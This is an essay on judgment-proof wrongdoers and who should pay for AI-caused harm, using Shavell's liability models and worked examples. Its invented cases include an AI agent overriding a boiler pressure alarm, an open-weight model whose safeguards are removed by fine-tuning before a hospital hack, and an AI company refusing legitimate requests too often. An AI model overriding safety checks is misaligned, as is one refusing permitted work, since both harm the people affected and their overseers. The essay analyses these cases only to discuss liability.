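# Judgment-proof wrongdoers and who should pay for harm caused with AI

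## What it means to be judgment-proof, and who could pay for AI harm

A person or company is judgment-proof when it cannot fully pay the damages for which it is legally liable. Damages are the money a court orders a wrongdoer to pay the person harmed. Some lawyers reserve the phrase for people with no assets. The economist Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), applied it to anyone who cannot pay in full, and most economic writing has followed him. By this definition, even a large company can be judgment-proof if it causes a large enough loss. Shavell's examples include nightclub fires, oil spills and drugs with harmful side effects. The victim bears the shortfall, which is the part of the damages the wrongdoer cannot pay, unless the law requires someone else to pay it.

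Artificial intelligence worsens the old problem of wrongdoers who can't pay for the harm they cause, because it lets people with little money do things that used to take a staff. One swindler can hold a thousand convincing conversations at once, and a five-person firm can hand its operations to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Both can do far more damage than they could ever pay for. Deciding who should pay then means considering several parties, from the person using the AI to the taxpayer.

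### How a wrongdoer comes to be unable to pay

The most obvious cause is a lack of money. Few people could pay a million-dollar judgment, and many legal systems bar creditors from taking certain assets, such as a pension, part of a person's wages, and sometimes the family home.

Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. Victims can normally collect only from the company itself, and its founders decide how little to put into it. Shavell noted that Delaware, the legal home of many large US corporations, set no minimum capital, and that Kentucky had dropped its requirement of $1,000. If the company goes bankrupt, a bank that took security over its assets is paid from them first. Someone the company injured is usually grouped with the unsecured creditors and may get only a small fraction of what they are owed. For an individual wrongdoer, bankruptcy can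 cancel the debt. US law makes exceptions for fraud and deliberate injury, but a debt that survives is worth little if the person has already spent the money.

A rich wrongdoer can also be judgment-proof if he keeps his assets in a country whose courts will not enforce the judgment. AI makes this more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that developers often build systems in one country that people use in others, and that the harm may occur far from where the system was made.

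A victim may also go uncompensated because nobody can find out who caused the harm. An unidentified wrongdoer falls strictly outside Shavell's definition, since no court has found him liable and he may have plenty of money. But the victim is no better off, and an attacker who is confident he won't be identified expects to pay nothing, just as one with no money does. The remedies differ, because better records might identify a hidden wrongdoer but wouldn't help a victim collect from one who can't pay.

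### What a shortfall damages

Courts make wrongdoers pay to deter harm and to compensate victims. When a wrongdoer cannot pay in full, liability does both less well. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. If the $100,000 accident happens, the victim collects $30,000 and bears the other $70,000.

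A remedy can repair one of these losses without repairing the other. A public fund can pay the victim without giving the injurer any reason to be careful. New Jersey and New York set up such funds for people hurt by drivers who could not pay. Prison may deter someone whom damages cannot, but it does not compensate the victim. Any proposal about AI harm should therefore be judged by whether it makes someone more careful and whether it gets the victim paid.

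Being "more careful" can also involve two different choices, one about care and one about activity level. Care means precautions that make harm less likely or less severe, such as testing an AI agent, limiting what it can do without approval, and having an employee check the risky steps. Activity level means whether and how much a business uses the agent, and a business that takes care with each task may still run far too many tasks.

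The two main liability rules are negligence, under which an injurer pays only if he took less care than the law requires, and strict liability, under which he pays for the harm he causes however careful he was. A business that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to consider whether running another agent task is worth the risk. Strict liability makes the business pay for those accidents too, but only up to the value of its assets.

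The people who most need one rule or the other are third parties, who are neither the injurer nor the injurer's customers. Customers can at least read reviews, ask for a lower price or go elsewhere. The woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic image never dealt with the company whose model produced it. Bengio and colleagues use this example to illustrate a market failure in which the cost of developing the product doesn't include all the harm it does to society, so companies may invest too little in preventing that harm.

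Potential victims could insure themselves, as drivers do against being hit by an uninsured motorist. Shavell accepts that this solves the compensation problem for well-informed people who buy such cover. But people often misjudge risks, especially new kinds, and a victim's insurance does nothing to restrain the injurer.

### The chain of possible payers

Several parties usually stand between an AI model and an injured person. The developer trains the underlying model, the deployer uses an AI system in its own service or operations, and the user gives the system its instructions. In a small firm, the deployer and the user may be the same person, and a large developer that sells its own chatbot is also a deployer. The developer's owners and lenders could also pay for harm, as could insurers and the state.

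| Possible payer | What it can control | What it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| User | Chooses the task, writes the instructions and decides what to do with the result. | Personal savings and income, often small next to the harm. |
| Deployer | Picks the system, sets its permissions and supervises its work. | The assets of the business, which may be a bank or a corner shop. |
| Developer | Decides how to train, test and safeguard the model, and who gets access to it. | Billions at the largest companies, very little at a small laboratory. |
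| Owners and lenders | Choose the managers and set the terms of funding. | Often a great deal, but limited liability shields the owners, and lenders normally owe victims nothing. |
| Insurers | Set premiums, conditions and exclusions. | Claims up to the limit of the policy, if anyone bought one. |
| The state | Writes safety rules, grants licences and prosecutes crimes. | More than anyone else, at the taxpayers' expense. |

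The user who sets out to do harm has the most control over whether it happens and often has the least money to pay for it. Insurers pay only if someone has bought cover, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains why a judgment-proof party won't buy it unless the law requires it to: the policy would cover liabilities to which that party is already practically immune.

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, lists several kinds of people whom lawmakers might fairly and efficiently hold liable: those whose bad conduct caused the damage, those who benefited from the activity, those who controlled the risk, and those who could avoid or insure the loss most cheaply. For technology that exposes the public to significant harm, the report favours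 strict liability for the operator, the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. If one operator decides on the use of the system and another defines its features and provides continuing support, the report puts strict liability on whichever has more control. Today, that often means comparing the deployer's control with that of a developer that runs the model on its own servers.

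None of these criteria is based simply on wealth. The group considered ability to pay at a later stage, when it judged compulsory insurance more suitable the less likely an operator is to be able to compensate victims. It also suggested compensation funds for victims whose valid claims go unpaid. That order seems right, because a rule based only on ability to pay may make someone pay who could have done nothing about the harm.

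The case for holding developers liable rests on their control over AI systems as well as their wealth. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes developers as often extremely well resourced and technically best equipped to detect and reduce safety problems, because they can keep privileged access to their systems. It also reports the main objection, that a developer who releases a model openly would struggle to prevent misuse and the resulting liability.

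Courts have not settled how to divide responsibility along the chain. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this the "many hands problem" because several actors help develop and operate an agent, and each may bear some of the responsibility. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harm from AI. Victims can already sue under ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs), but they may be unable to trace an injury to a particular design choice, especially since companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. A victim therefore has to find a party that can pay and also show that this party is legally responsible.

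### Could the AI system pay for itself?

The first obstacle to suing an AI agent for harm it caused is that a defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity such as a company that can hold rights and owe debts. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system has that status so far. The paper cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which the airline tried to treat its website chatbot as responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal refused to accept this.

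Legislators could change that, but the second obstacle is money. An AI system cannot go to jail, and *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that it may be judgment-proof if it has only the assets its creators gave it. Those creators would have a strong incentive to give it few. Personhood without assets would move the debt from a company that might be able to pay to a machine that could not, leaving the victim worse off. The Expert Group saw no need for a separate legal personality, since existing persons or bodies can be held responsible for the harm. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) also argues against AI personhood.

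The law could require an AI agent to have money. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let his slave manage, and whose value capped the master's liability. The modern version would be registered capital or insurance for each agent, which could cover harm up to the size of the fund. But the paper also warns that a penalized agent could copy itself and obtain fresh credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" abandon its debts and restart the business under a new name. The registered money would therefore have to remain available to victims after the agent abandons its old identity.

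*Law at the Speed of AI* summarises the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that existing statutes on limited liability companies let an operating agreement give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions. An autonomous system could then direct a company with its own bank account. A victim could sue the company, but it might have no money to pay damages.

Argentina's government has tried to go further with a bill for "non-human corporations" run by AI agents. Stanciuc's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reported that these companies would have their own assets and need no shareholders. Even the most autonomous form, however, required a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. The government retreated further in August 2026, and automated companies would now need a natural or legal person to answer for them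 (iProfesional, *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana*, 2026). The bill was still pending in late September, when experts in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) said it would make the country a laboratory of artificial impunity. The August change leaves a gap, because the legal person could be another company with just as few assets.

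Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), argue by contrast that highly capable AI systems should have basic private law rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts. A system that earned and kept its own money could in principle use it to pay damages. Until the law allows that, an agent can pay only what some person or company has set aside for it, and we still have to decide which people in the chain should pay.

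### Four cases

Different kinds of AI harm leave different payers within reach. Four cases cover most of the ground; the sums are invented.

1. A poor or anonymous user commits a crime with a model's help. He uses a commercial AI service to write messages and imitate voices, and takes $400,000 from retired people. By the time the police find him he has $5,000, so the shortfall is $395,000. If they never find him, it is the whole sum. The developer runs the model on its own servers, so it could have watched for fraud, kept records and closed the account.

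2. A small business has an AI agent that injures outsiders. A heating company with assets of $200,000 lets the agent adjust its clients' boilers remotely. The agent overrides a pressure alarm, a boiler explodes, and passers-by suffer injuries worth $2 million. The shortfall is $1.8 million. Nobody meant any harm and everybody knows whose agent it was. The open questions are how much of the blame belongs to the developer, and whether the business should have been running the agent without insurance.

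3. A large developer's model causes losses beyond the developer's worth. Hospitals, banks and utilities all rely on the same model, and a fault in it disrupts them together. Bengio and colleagues describe the mechanism: a small number of models underpin applications in many sectors, so one flaw can spread through all of them. Suppose the losses come to $300 billion and the developer was worth $100 billion the day before. The shortfall is at least $200 billion, and probably more, because much of a developer's value lies in its reputation and expected sales, which would collapse along with the systems. Sending the bill upstream no longer helps, since the developer is already the defendant. That leaves its owners and lenders, insurers and the state.

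4. An unknown person misuses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer. He removes the model's safeguards by training it further, uses it to break into a hospital network, does $50 million of damage and disappears. The whole $50 million is a shortfall. Unlike the company in the fraud case, the developer has no account to close and no record of what he typed, and Bengio and colleagues report fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard such models. The developer may well have the $50 million. What it could have done about this user, once the files were public, is much less clear, and its one decisive choice may have been whether to release them at all.

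## How limited assets weaken the reason to take care

In 1986 Shavell set out a short mathematical model of how much limited assets weaken an injurer's reasons to take care and to stay out of a dangerous business. Much of the later economic writing on judgment-proof wrongdoers starts from that model and changes one of its assumptions.

### Shavell's model

In Shavell's (2005) model, from *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, only the injurer can affect the risk. He spends x on care, and the probability of an accident is then p(x). More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar spent on care reduces the probability by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, and the injurer has assets y.

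The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by its size:

x + p(x)h

The best level of care minimizes this total. The injurer reaches it when the last dollar he spends on care reduces expected harm by one dollar.

Under strict liability the injurer owes h after every accident, but he can't pay more than he has. The cost he expects to bear himself is therefore

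x + p(x)min(y, h)

where min(y, h) means whichever of the two is smaller. If his assets cover the harm, this is the same as the cost to society, and he chooses the best level of care out of self-interest. If they don't, he stops when the last dollar of care saves him one dollar, which is too soon. An injurer whose assets equal a tenth of the harm stops at a point where another dollar of care would have prevented almost ten dollars of expected harm. Shavell proves that the poorer he is, the less care he takes and the higher the total cost to society. Below some level of assets he may take no care at all.

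The same ceiling also affects whether he engages in the activity at all. He goes ahead if his gain exceeds x + p(x)y, although society benefits only if the gain exceeds x + p(x)h. Shavell imagines an electric company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because it can lose no more than $100 million.

Shavell credits Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) with an earlier analysis of how limited assets affect care under strict liability and negligence. Shavell added the choices of whether to engage in the activity and whether to buy insurance.

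### A worked example: the payments agent

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to make payments for its clients, and a serious failure would cost outsiders $10 million. The chance of such a failure is 2% a year, which the firm could cut to 1% by spending $50,000 a year on safeguards, such as a second check on unusual transfers.

Safeguards reduce the expected harm from $200,000 a year to $100,000, so spending $50,000 on them is worthwhile for society. But a firm worth $1 million can lose no more than that. Cutting the probability of harm by one percentage point therefore saves it only $10,000 a year, so it skips the safeguards.

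A richer firm would install the safeguards. Under strict liability they save a firm 1% of its assets each year, which matches their $50,000 annual cost once the firm has $5 million. Such a firm takes the right care even though it could pay only half the harm, because the safeguards cost half of what they save society. If they cost $90,000, which is still less than they save society, a firm would need $9 million before it bought them.

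The $1 million firm also enters the business too readily. It expects to lose 2% of $1 million, or $20,000 a year, so it benefits from using the agent whenever its gain exceeds that amount, even though the expected harm is $200,000 a year. If the firm gains $30,000 a year, society is $170,000 a year worse off. Even with the safeguards in place, care and expected harm together cost society $150,000 a year, so a firm that gains less than that should not use the agent at all.

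These sums leave out the firm's retained profits, which victims could also claim. Shavell notes that counting them would generally raise the level of care. They make little difference here, because with $300,000 of retained profit the firm would have $1.3 million at stake, and safeguards that cost $50,000 would save it only $13,000 a year.

### Negligence compared with strict liability

Now suppose the rule is negligence and the courts regard the safeguards as the care the law requires. A firm that installs them owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the safeguards eliminate its expected payments, whereas under strict liability they only halve them. A careless firm's expected payments are 2% of its assets each year, which equals the $50,000 cost of the safeguards when the firm has $2.5 million. A firm with assets between $2.5 million and $5 million therefore installs the safeguards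 under negligence but not under strict liability.

The drawback, as always with negligence, is that a careful firm decides whether to engage in the activity without considering the harm it will still cause. The table shows both choices for firms of different sizes.

| Firm's assets | Safeguards under strict liability | Enters for a yearly gain above | Safeguards under negligence | Enters for a yearly gain above |
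|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No | $20,000 | No | $20,000 |
| $3 million | No | $60,000 | Yes | $50,000 |
| $6 million | Yes | $110,000 | Yes | $50,000 |
| $10 million | Yes | $150,000 | Yes | $50,000 |

For the $3 million firm, negligence is the better rule. The firm enters too readily under both rules, but it causes half as much expected harm under negligence. For the $10 million firm, strict liability is better, because the firm takes the same care under both rules but under strict liability enters only if its gain exceeds the full cost to society. Strict liability also compensates that firm's victims, whereas under negligence the victims of a careful firm get nothing, even if the firm could afford to compensate them. Neither rule leads the $1 million firm to take any care.

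The advantage of negligence depends on how courts treat causation. The $2.5 million threshold assumes that a careless firm pays for every accident it has. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2008) point out in *Disappearing Defendants versus Judgment-Proof Injurers* that negligence can do worse than strict liability if a careless defendant can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. In the payments example, half of the careless firm's accidents would have happened anyway, since the probability of an accident is 1% even with safeguards. If the firm pays only for the other half, carelessness costs it 1% of its assets on average, and the threshold returns to $5 million.

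The effect of a negligence rule then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a court can't tell which failures the safeguards would have stopped and makes the careless firm pay for all of them, the threshold stays at $2.5 million. If victims must prove that the safeguards would have stopped the failure and usually can't, a careless firm pays for hardly any accidents, and the rule may give it very little reason to take care. This could be a serious problem with AI agents, whose failures are often hard to reconstruct.

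Ganuza and Gómez (2008) argue in *Realistic Standards* that courts might get poor firms to take more care by setting a lower standard. The $1 million firm ignores a duty that costs $50,000 a year because ignoring it costs only $20,000. Suppose the law instead required a simpler check that costs $15,000 and cuts the probability of failure from 2% to 1.5%. The firm would comply, since $15,000 is less than $20,000, and expected harm would fall by $50,000.

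The idea is clever, but I would not want courts to rely on it. They would have to know what each defendant was worth when it chose its precautions, and a firm could lower its own legal duty by keeping fewer assets.

### Why the firm goes without insurance

The $1 million firm could buy insurance for the full $10 million, but nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that the firm would never bear itself. For Shavell's injurer, who has $30,000 and might owe $100,000, the proportion is seven-tenths. Without safeguards, a policy priced at the expected claims alone would cost the payments firm $200,000 a year but relieve it of an expected loss of $20,000.

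A smaller policy is no better. Cover of $1 million would cost $20,000 a year. After a failure, the victims would take the insurer's $1 million and the firm's remaining $980,000, so the firm would still be ruined. Its expected yearly cost would rise from $20,000 to $39,600, and only the victims would benefit.

Some owners dislike risk enough to pay more than their expected loss for insurance. Shavell finds that even these owners buy no cover if their assets are below a certain level. They have even less reason to insure under a negligence rule, because they can avoid liability by taking the required care. They might still buy some cover if they fear that a court will wrongly find them careless.

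### When victims bear part of the cost of care

Shavell's model treats care as effort, such as paying attention, which does not reduce the injurer's assets, but safeguards for an AI agent usually cost money. In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, Beard (1990) showed that when care costs money, a firm at risk of bankruptcy can take too much care rather than too little.

A bankrupt firm's victims cannot collect the money it has already spent on safeguards. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, calculate that each dollar of care therefore effectively costs such a firm one dollar times the probability that no accident occurs. If an accident has a 50% probability, a dollar of care costs the firm 50 cents, and the victims bear the rest through lower compensation.

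Suppose a firm with $10 million has a 60% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and can reduce that chance to 50% by spending $1.2 million on a precaution. The precaution is wasteful, because it prevents only $1 million of expected harm. But the firm buys it, because doing so lowers its own expected loss from $6 million to $5.6 million: the $1.2 million it spends, plus a 50% chance of losing the remaining $8.8 million. A firm with $20 million would rightly refuse, because it would have to pay its victims in full either way.

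The discount matters little for rare disasters. With the payments agent's safeguards in place, the probability of a failure is 1%, so the discount is one cent on the dollar and lowers the strict liability threshold from $5 million to $4.95 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also concludes that Beard's effect would not offset the judgment-proof problem for unlikely catastrophes.

### Precautions that limit the damage

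Some precautions make an accident less harmful without making it less likely. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2004) finds that a firm unable to pay for the harm spends nothing on these precautions.

Suppose the payments firm could limit how much the agent can transfer in a day. The limit leaves the probability of a failure at 2% but halves the harm to $5 million. Like the safeguards, it costs $50,000 a year and saves society $100,000. The safeguards would have saved the $1 million firm $10,000, but the transfer limit saves it nothing, because it loses its $1 million whether it owes $5 million or $10 million.

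Under strict liability, the limit saves a firm money only if the firm has more than $7.5 million in assets. With the limit, the firm spends $50,000 and expects to pay $100,000 a year in damages, for a total of $150,000, which is 2% of $7.5 million. Many sensible precautions with AI agents are of this kind, including narrow permissions, backups and a quick way to shut the agent down. Small firms may neglect them even more than they neglect testing.

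Negligence does better here. If courts require the transfer limit, a firm without it risks 2% of its assets each year, and the threshold is again $2.5 million. Where precautions can affect the size of the harm, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest also favour negligence, with damages equal to the actual harm (*Judgment proofness under four different precaution technologies*, 2005).

A firm that can choose both kinds of precaution may pick the wrong mix. It may drop the transfer limit, since the extra harm falls on the victims, and overspend on preventing failures, since any failure would now take all its assets. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that this can happen even to a firm that could have paid in full if it had chosen the right mix. Unlike Beard's effect, this problem does not depend on victims bearing part of the cost of care, so it can also arise when accidents are rare.

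A rich firm that might escape identification has a different incentive. If victims have a 50% chance of tracing it, the firm expects to pay half of any harm it causes, and the transfer limit still saves it $50,000 a year. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan treat the two problems separately because insolvency caps damages, while the chance of escape reduces them in proportion.

### Evidence on how people behave

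Laboratory experiments partly support the theory. In *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, Jacob, Lambert and Garcia (2021) studied pairs of firms that jointly caused harm and could invest in reducing the size of that harm. Firms that could not pay their full share invested too little, as the theory predicts.

Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart (2012), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, found that strict liability and negligence worked equally well in their experiment, and that both worked better than no liability. As theory predicted for their set-up, a firm's ability to pay made no difference to its investment in safety. But participants took far more care without liability than the theory predicted, and liability increased care less than expected. Some people evidently take care for reasons other than the damages they might owe, so the theory may exaggerate how careless a poor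 firm would be.

Evidence from real businesses probably deserves more weight, because their owners have their own money at stake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in studies of environmental harm, including one on oil and gas drilling.

### Safety rules and criminal penalties

The state could order the payments firm to install the safeguards. This would correct the lack of care if the regulator knows which safeguards work and can check that the firm uses them. But as Shavell points out, it would not stop firms from entering the business too readily, because a firm that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. Under strict liability, the $1 million firm would spend $50,000 on safeguards and expect to lose another $10,000 a year in damages. It would enter for any gain above $60,000, although the activity costs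 society $150,000.

A regulator could also refuse some firms permission to use such agents. To do this well, it would need to know how much each firm gains from using them, and firms have an incentive to exaggerate that gain.

A criminal fine adds little if the firm would lose everything anyway, but its managers may still fear prison. Shavell cautions that criminal punishment is costly for society to impose. Prison is an obvious response to the swindler who uses AI to rob retired people, if the police can find him, but it is much harder to justify for the owner of a heating company whose agent overrode a pressure alarm by mistake.

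Even if the payments firm, with $1 million in assets, obeys every safety rule, the agent may still fail, and the victims would be owed at least $9 million more than the firm has.

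## When users cannot pay: charging the shortfall to the developer

The developer of the model behind the payments firm's agent may have many times the missing $9 million. Making the developer pay would compensate the victims, but whether it would also prevent failures depends on how the developer responds. The developer might make the agent safer, charge more for it, screen its customers, or stop selling to firms like this one.

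### The bargaining argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued that when people can bargain easily, it matters little which of them the law makes liable, because they will agree on the cheapest way to deal with the harm. After a shooting, for example, the law could hold liable the gunman, the shop that sold him the gun or its manufacturer. If the shop were liable, it could require every buyer to carry insurance against committing a violent crime. Insurers would charge dangerous buyers more or turn them away, so the buyers who create the risk would end up bearing the cost.

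A payments firm with $10 million could bargain in the same way. The second check on unusual transfers costs less than the harm it prevents, so if the firm is liable, it will install the check or pay the developer to build one in. If the developer is liable, it will build the check in and raise its price to cover the cost.

None of this works if the gunman has no money. His promise to reimburse the shop is worthless, and an insurance requirement won't stop him if he is willing to steal the gun. The law then has to first charge someone further up the supply chain who can pay, and who can pass the cost down through prices and conditions of sale. For harms that users can pay for, it makes more sense to charge whoever can most easily prevent them, usually the user, which also avoids the contracts needed to pass the cost along. Much of the disagreement over AI liability is therefore about how large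 the harms will be.

Critics of charging the seller object that it ignores the harm a product prevents. Guns may deter burglars as well as arm them, and if a gun shop must pay for the harm its guns do but earns nothing for the harm they prevent, it will sell too few. Similarly, a language model that writes a fraudster's messages may also help a bank detect them. Governments could subsidize such benefits separately, and developers already collect part of them through what their customers pay. But a court can estimate the losses from a fraud much more easily than anyone can count the frauds that were prevented, so a liability rule will tend to give the harms too much weight.

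Theft raises a different difficulty, because the police can do more than the shop about a gun stolen from a customer's house. A liable shop would still have reason to lock up its own stock and refuse buyers who seem careless, and it could raise its prices to spread the remaining cost among its customers. An AI company can do more than the shop, because it can close a stolen account when it notices odd activity.

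The bargaining argument is weakest for open-source software. Anyone can take the product without paying, so the supplier has no sale through which to pass on the cost. That would remain true even if legislators overrode the disclaimers in the licence.

### Making the developer pay only the shortfall

Hay and Spier (2004), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, worked out when a manufacturer should pay for harm that a customer does to somebody else. They compared a rule that charges only the customer with residual liability, under which the manufacturer pays only what the customer cannot. (The phrase has another meaning in some writing on robots. Parisi (2023), in *Liability or No Liability?*, uses "manufacturer's residual liability" for a rule that makes the manufacturer bear the losses from accidents in which nobody was negligent.)

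Hay and Spier assume a competitive market in which customers can see how safe a product is, but manufacturers can't see how carefully customers use it. If customers can pay for all the harm they cause, charging them alone is best. They then use the product carefully, pay extra for safety features that are worth the money, and buy only if their gain exceeds the full cost. Charging the manufacturer instead would make things worse, because customers would lose their reason to be careful and the manufacturer couldn't monitor them.

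Customers who can't pay for the harm they cause take too little care and buy too much, and manufacturers sell them the cheap, dangerous products they prefer. Hay and Spier prove that when customers are all alike, the best of the strict liability rules they consider is residual liability, under which the manufacturer pays whatever the customer can't.

The proof is easiest to follow in the notation of Shavell's model. The user spends x on care and has assets y, which are less than the harm h. The developer spends z on safety for each customer, and the probability of an accident, p(x, z), falls as either of them spends more. Competition pushes the price down to the developer's cost, including the shortfall it expects to pay:

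price = z + p(x, z)(h − y)

The user pays this price, spends x on care and expects to lose p(x, z)y in damages. His total cost is

x + z + p(x, z)h

which is the full cost to society. He therefore buys only if the product is worth that much to him. Developers compete to make this total as low as possible, which leads them to choose the right level of safety. The user's own care remains too low, as in Shavell's model.

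In the payments example, the developer owes the $9 million shortfall. If it builds the second check into the agent for $50,000 a year, the chance of a failure falls from 2% to 1%, and the developer's expected shortfall payments fall by $90,000 a year. The firm would never have bought the check itself. The developer has to recover $140,000 a year through its price: $50,000 for the check and $90,000 for the shortfalls it still expects. The firm also expects to lose $10,000 a year, so it uses the agent only if it gains more than $150,000 a year, which is what the activity costs society. A firm that gains only $30,000 rightly stops using the agent.

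Hay and Spier point out that a tax equal to the expected harm could also keep such a firm out of the business. But a tax alone wouldn't give the developer a reason to build the check.

### When customers differ

Now suppose the developer has ten customers, the risky payments firm and nine harmless firms, and can't tell them apart. Without the check, it expects to pay $180,000 a year for the risky firm's shortfalls, so it adds $18,000 to each customer's price. Building the check for $50,000 cuts its total cost to $140,000 and the surcharge to $14,000. Either way, the nine harmless firms pay for a danger they didn't create. Those that gain too little from the agent to justify the surcharge leave, which raises it for the rest and may lead more to leave.

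Suppose each of the nine harmless firms gains $12,000 a year from the agent. All nine leave, and society loses $108,000 a year. If the risky firm gains only $30,000, it leaves too. That saves society $170,000, which is the $200,000 of expected harm the firm would have caused by running the agent without the check, minus its $30,000 gain. Residual liability is still worthwhile in this case. But if the risky firm gains $160,000, it stays and pays the whole surcharge. Society is then $50,000 better off than if the firm had run the agent without the check, but this is less than the $108,000 lost when the harmless firms left.

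Hay and Spier's own example is starker. A product costs $10 to make. Harmless buyers make up 99% of the market and value it at $12.99, while the other 1% value it at $310.01 and cause $300 of harm each. If only buyers are liable and none of them can pay, everyone buys at $10. Residual liability raises the price by the average harm of $3, to $13, which is one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay. They stop buying and the price rises to $310, leaving only the dangerous buyers, whose purchases each benefit society by one cent.

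Whether residual liability is better than charging buyers alone depends on who gives up the product first when the price rises. It is better if dangerous buyers are more sensitive to price than harmless ones, but may be better or worse if harmless buyers are more sensitive. With deliberate misuse of AI, harmless buyers are probably more sensitive, because a swindler who expects to take $400,000 will hardly notice a surcharge that makes a student cancel. Courts could reduce the developer's share of the damages to keep more harmless customers in the market, but Hay and Spier caution that courts would need to know a great deal about demand. The reduction would also weaken the developer's reason to design a safer product.

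Customers can also differ in wealth. If some could pay for any harm and others for none, a single price would include a charge for the harm that insolvent customers couldn't pay for. Solvent customers would pay twice, once through the price and again after an accident. A rival could attract them with a safer, more expensive product that only customers with money to lose would want. Hay and Spier show that in a competitive market, solvent customers end up with products whose extra safety isn't worth its cost. For example, a bank might choose an agent that asks permission so often that it saves little work. Residual liability is still the better rule if enough customers are insolvent, but holding only customers liable is better if most can pay.

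Some of these answers change when the seller has market power. In *Probing the case for manufacturer liability for harms caused by judgment-proof consumers*, Friehe, Rössler and Schulte (2023) studied a single seller with no competitors. In their model, if customers differ only in wealth, residual liability, which charges the seller for whatever customers cannot pay, does at least as well as charging customers alone, because no rival can attract the solvent customers.

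They found that the case for residual liability is weaker when customers differ in how much harm they might do. Suppose two firms have $1 million each, but one could cause $10 million of harm and the other $100 million. Both can lose only $1 million, so a safer agent is worth the same to both. The seller therefore can't separate them by offering different versions at different prices, and has to serve both or neither. Under residual liability it may serve neither, even if serving both would benefit society.

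The difficulty disappears if the seller can tell what kind of customer it is serving. Friehe and colleagues show that residual liability then gives even a monopolist the right incentives to make its product safe and to choose its customers well. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can learn far more about its customers than a gun manufacturer can.

### Finding and removing harmful customers

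Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, studied a business that can investigate its customers as well as charge them. Their example is an online platform that sells firms access to its users. Some of the firms are harmful, and the platform can spend money on auditing, which means detecting and blocking the harmful ones. For an AI service, the account holders correspond to the firms, and the people they injure correspond to the platform's users. Hua and Spier say that their main analysis would be the same if the victims were bystanders. Rysman's (2023) commentary on their paper, also titled *Holding Platforms Liable*, makes the same point.

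If the firms can pay for the harm they cause, the platform doesn't need to be liable. If the firms are poor enough and the platform isn't liable, it sells to the harmful ones without auditing. Under residual liability, the platform must pay for whatever harm the firms cannot, and it can respond by raising its price or by auditing.

Suppose an honest user gains $2,000 a year from an AI service, while a harmful user gains $5,000 but has a 10% chance of doing $100,000 of harm. If the harmful user had $30,000 to lose, he would expect to pay $3,000 in damages, leaving him with the same $2,000 gain as the honest user. If he had more to lose, he would gain less than the honest user, and the company could set a price that only honest users would pay. If he had less to lose, any price high enough to drive him away would drive honest users away first, so the company would have to find him by auditing.

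An AI company can check a customer's identity when he opens an account, watch for patterns such as thousands of similar messages to strangers, refuse particular requests and close the account. If developers were charged the shortfall, the company whose customer took $400,000 from retired people would owe the $395,000 he couldn't pay, far more than it would lose by closing his account. However, a court might not hold the company liable for his crime. Hay and Spier note that US courts have traditionally refused to charge manufacturers for injuries their customers deliberately caused.

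The best amount of liability may be less than the full shortfall. Suppose the harmful user has no assets and the company charges every user $2,000. Letting him stay costs society $5,000 a year: $10,000 in expected harm minus his $5,000 gain. If the company owes the whole $100,000, it collects his $2,000 fee but expects to pay $10,000 in damages. It therefore loses $8,000 on him and spends too much on finding users like him. If it owed $70,000, its loss would be $5,000, the same as society's, and it would spend the right amount on audits.

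That calculation counts the harmful user's gain as a benefit to society. This makes sense for a careless business that does useful work, but a swindler's gain comes from his victims. If we exclude the $3,000 he keeps after paying the fee, letting him stay costs society $8,000, the same amount the company loses if it owes the full shortfall. The case for a discount is therefore much weaker for fraud than for carelessness.

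Auditing also catches people who have done nothing wrong. Hua and Spier find that if a platform sometimes blocks harmless firms by mistake, its liability should if anything be higher, because losing those firms' fees discourages it from auditing. But in their main model the platform can charge a harmless firm as much as the firm gains, whereas AI services often charge far less than their answers are worth. A nurse who can't get an answer about an overdose loses much more than the company does by refusing her, so a liable company is likely to refuse too often.

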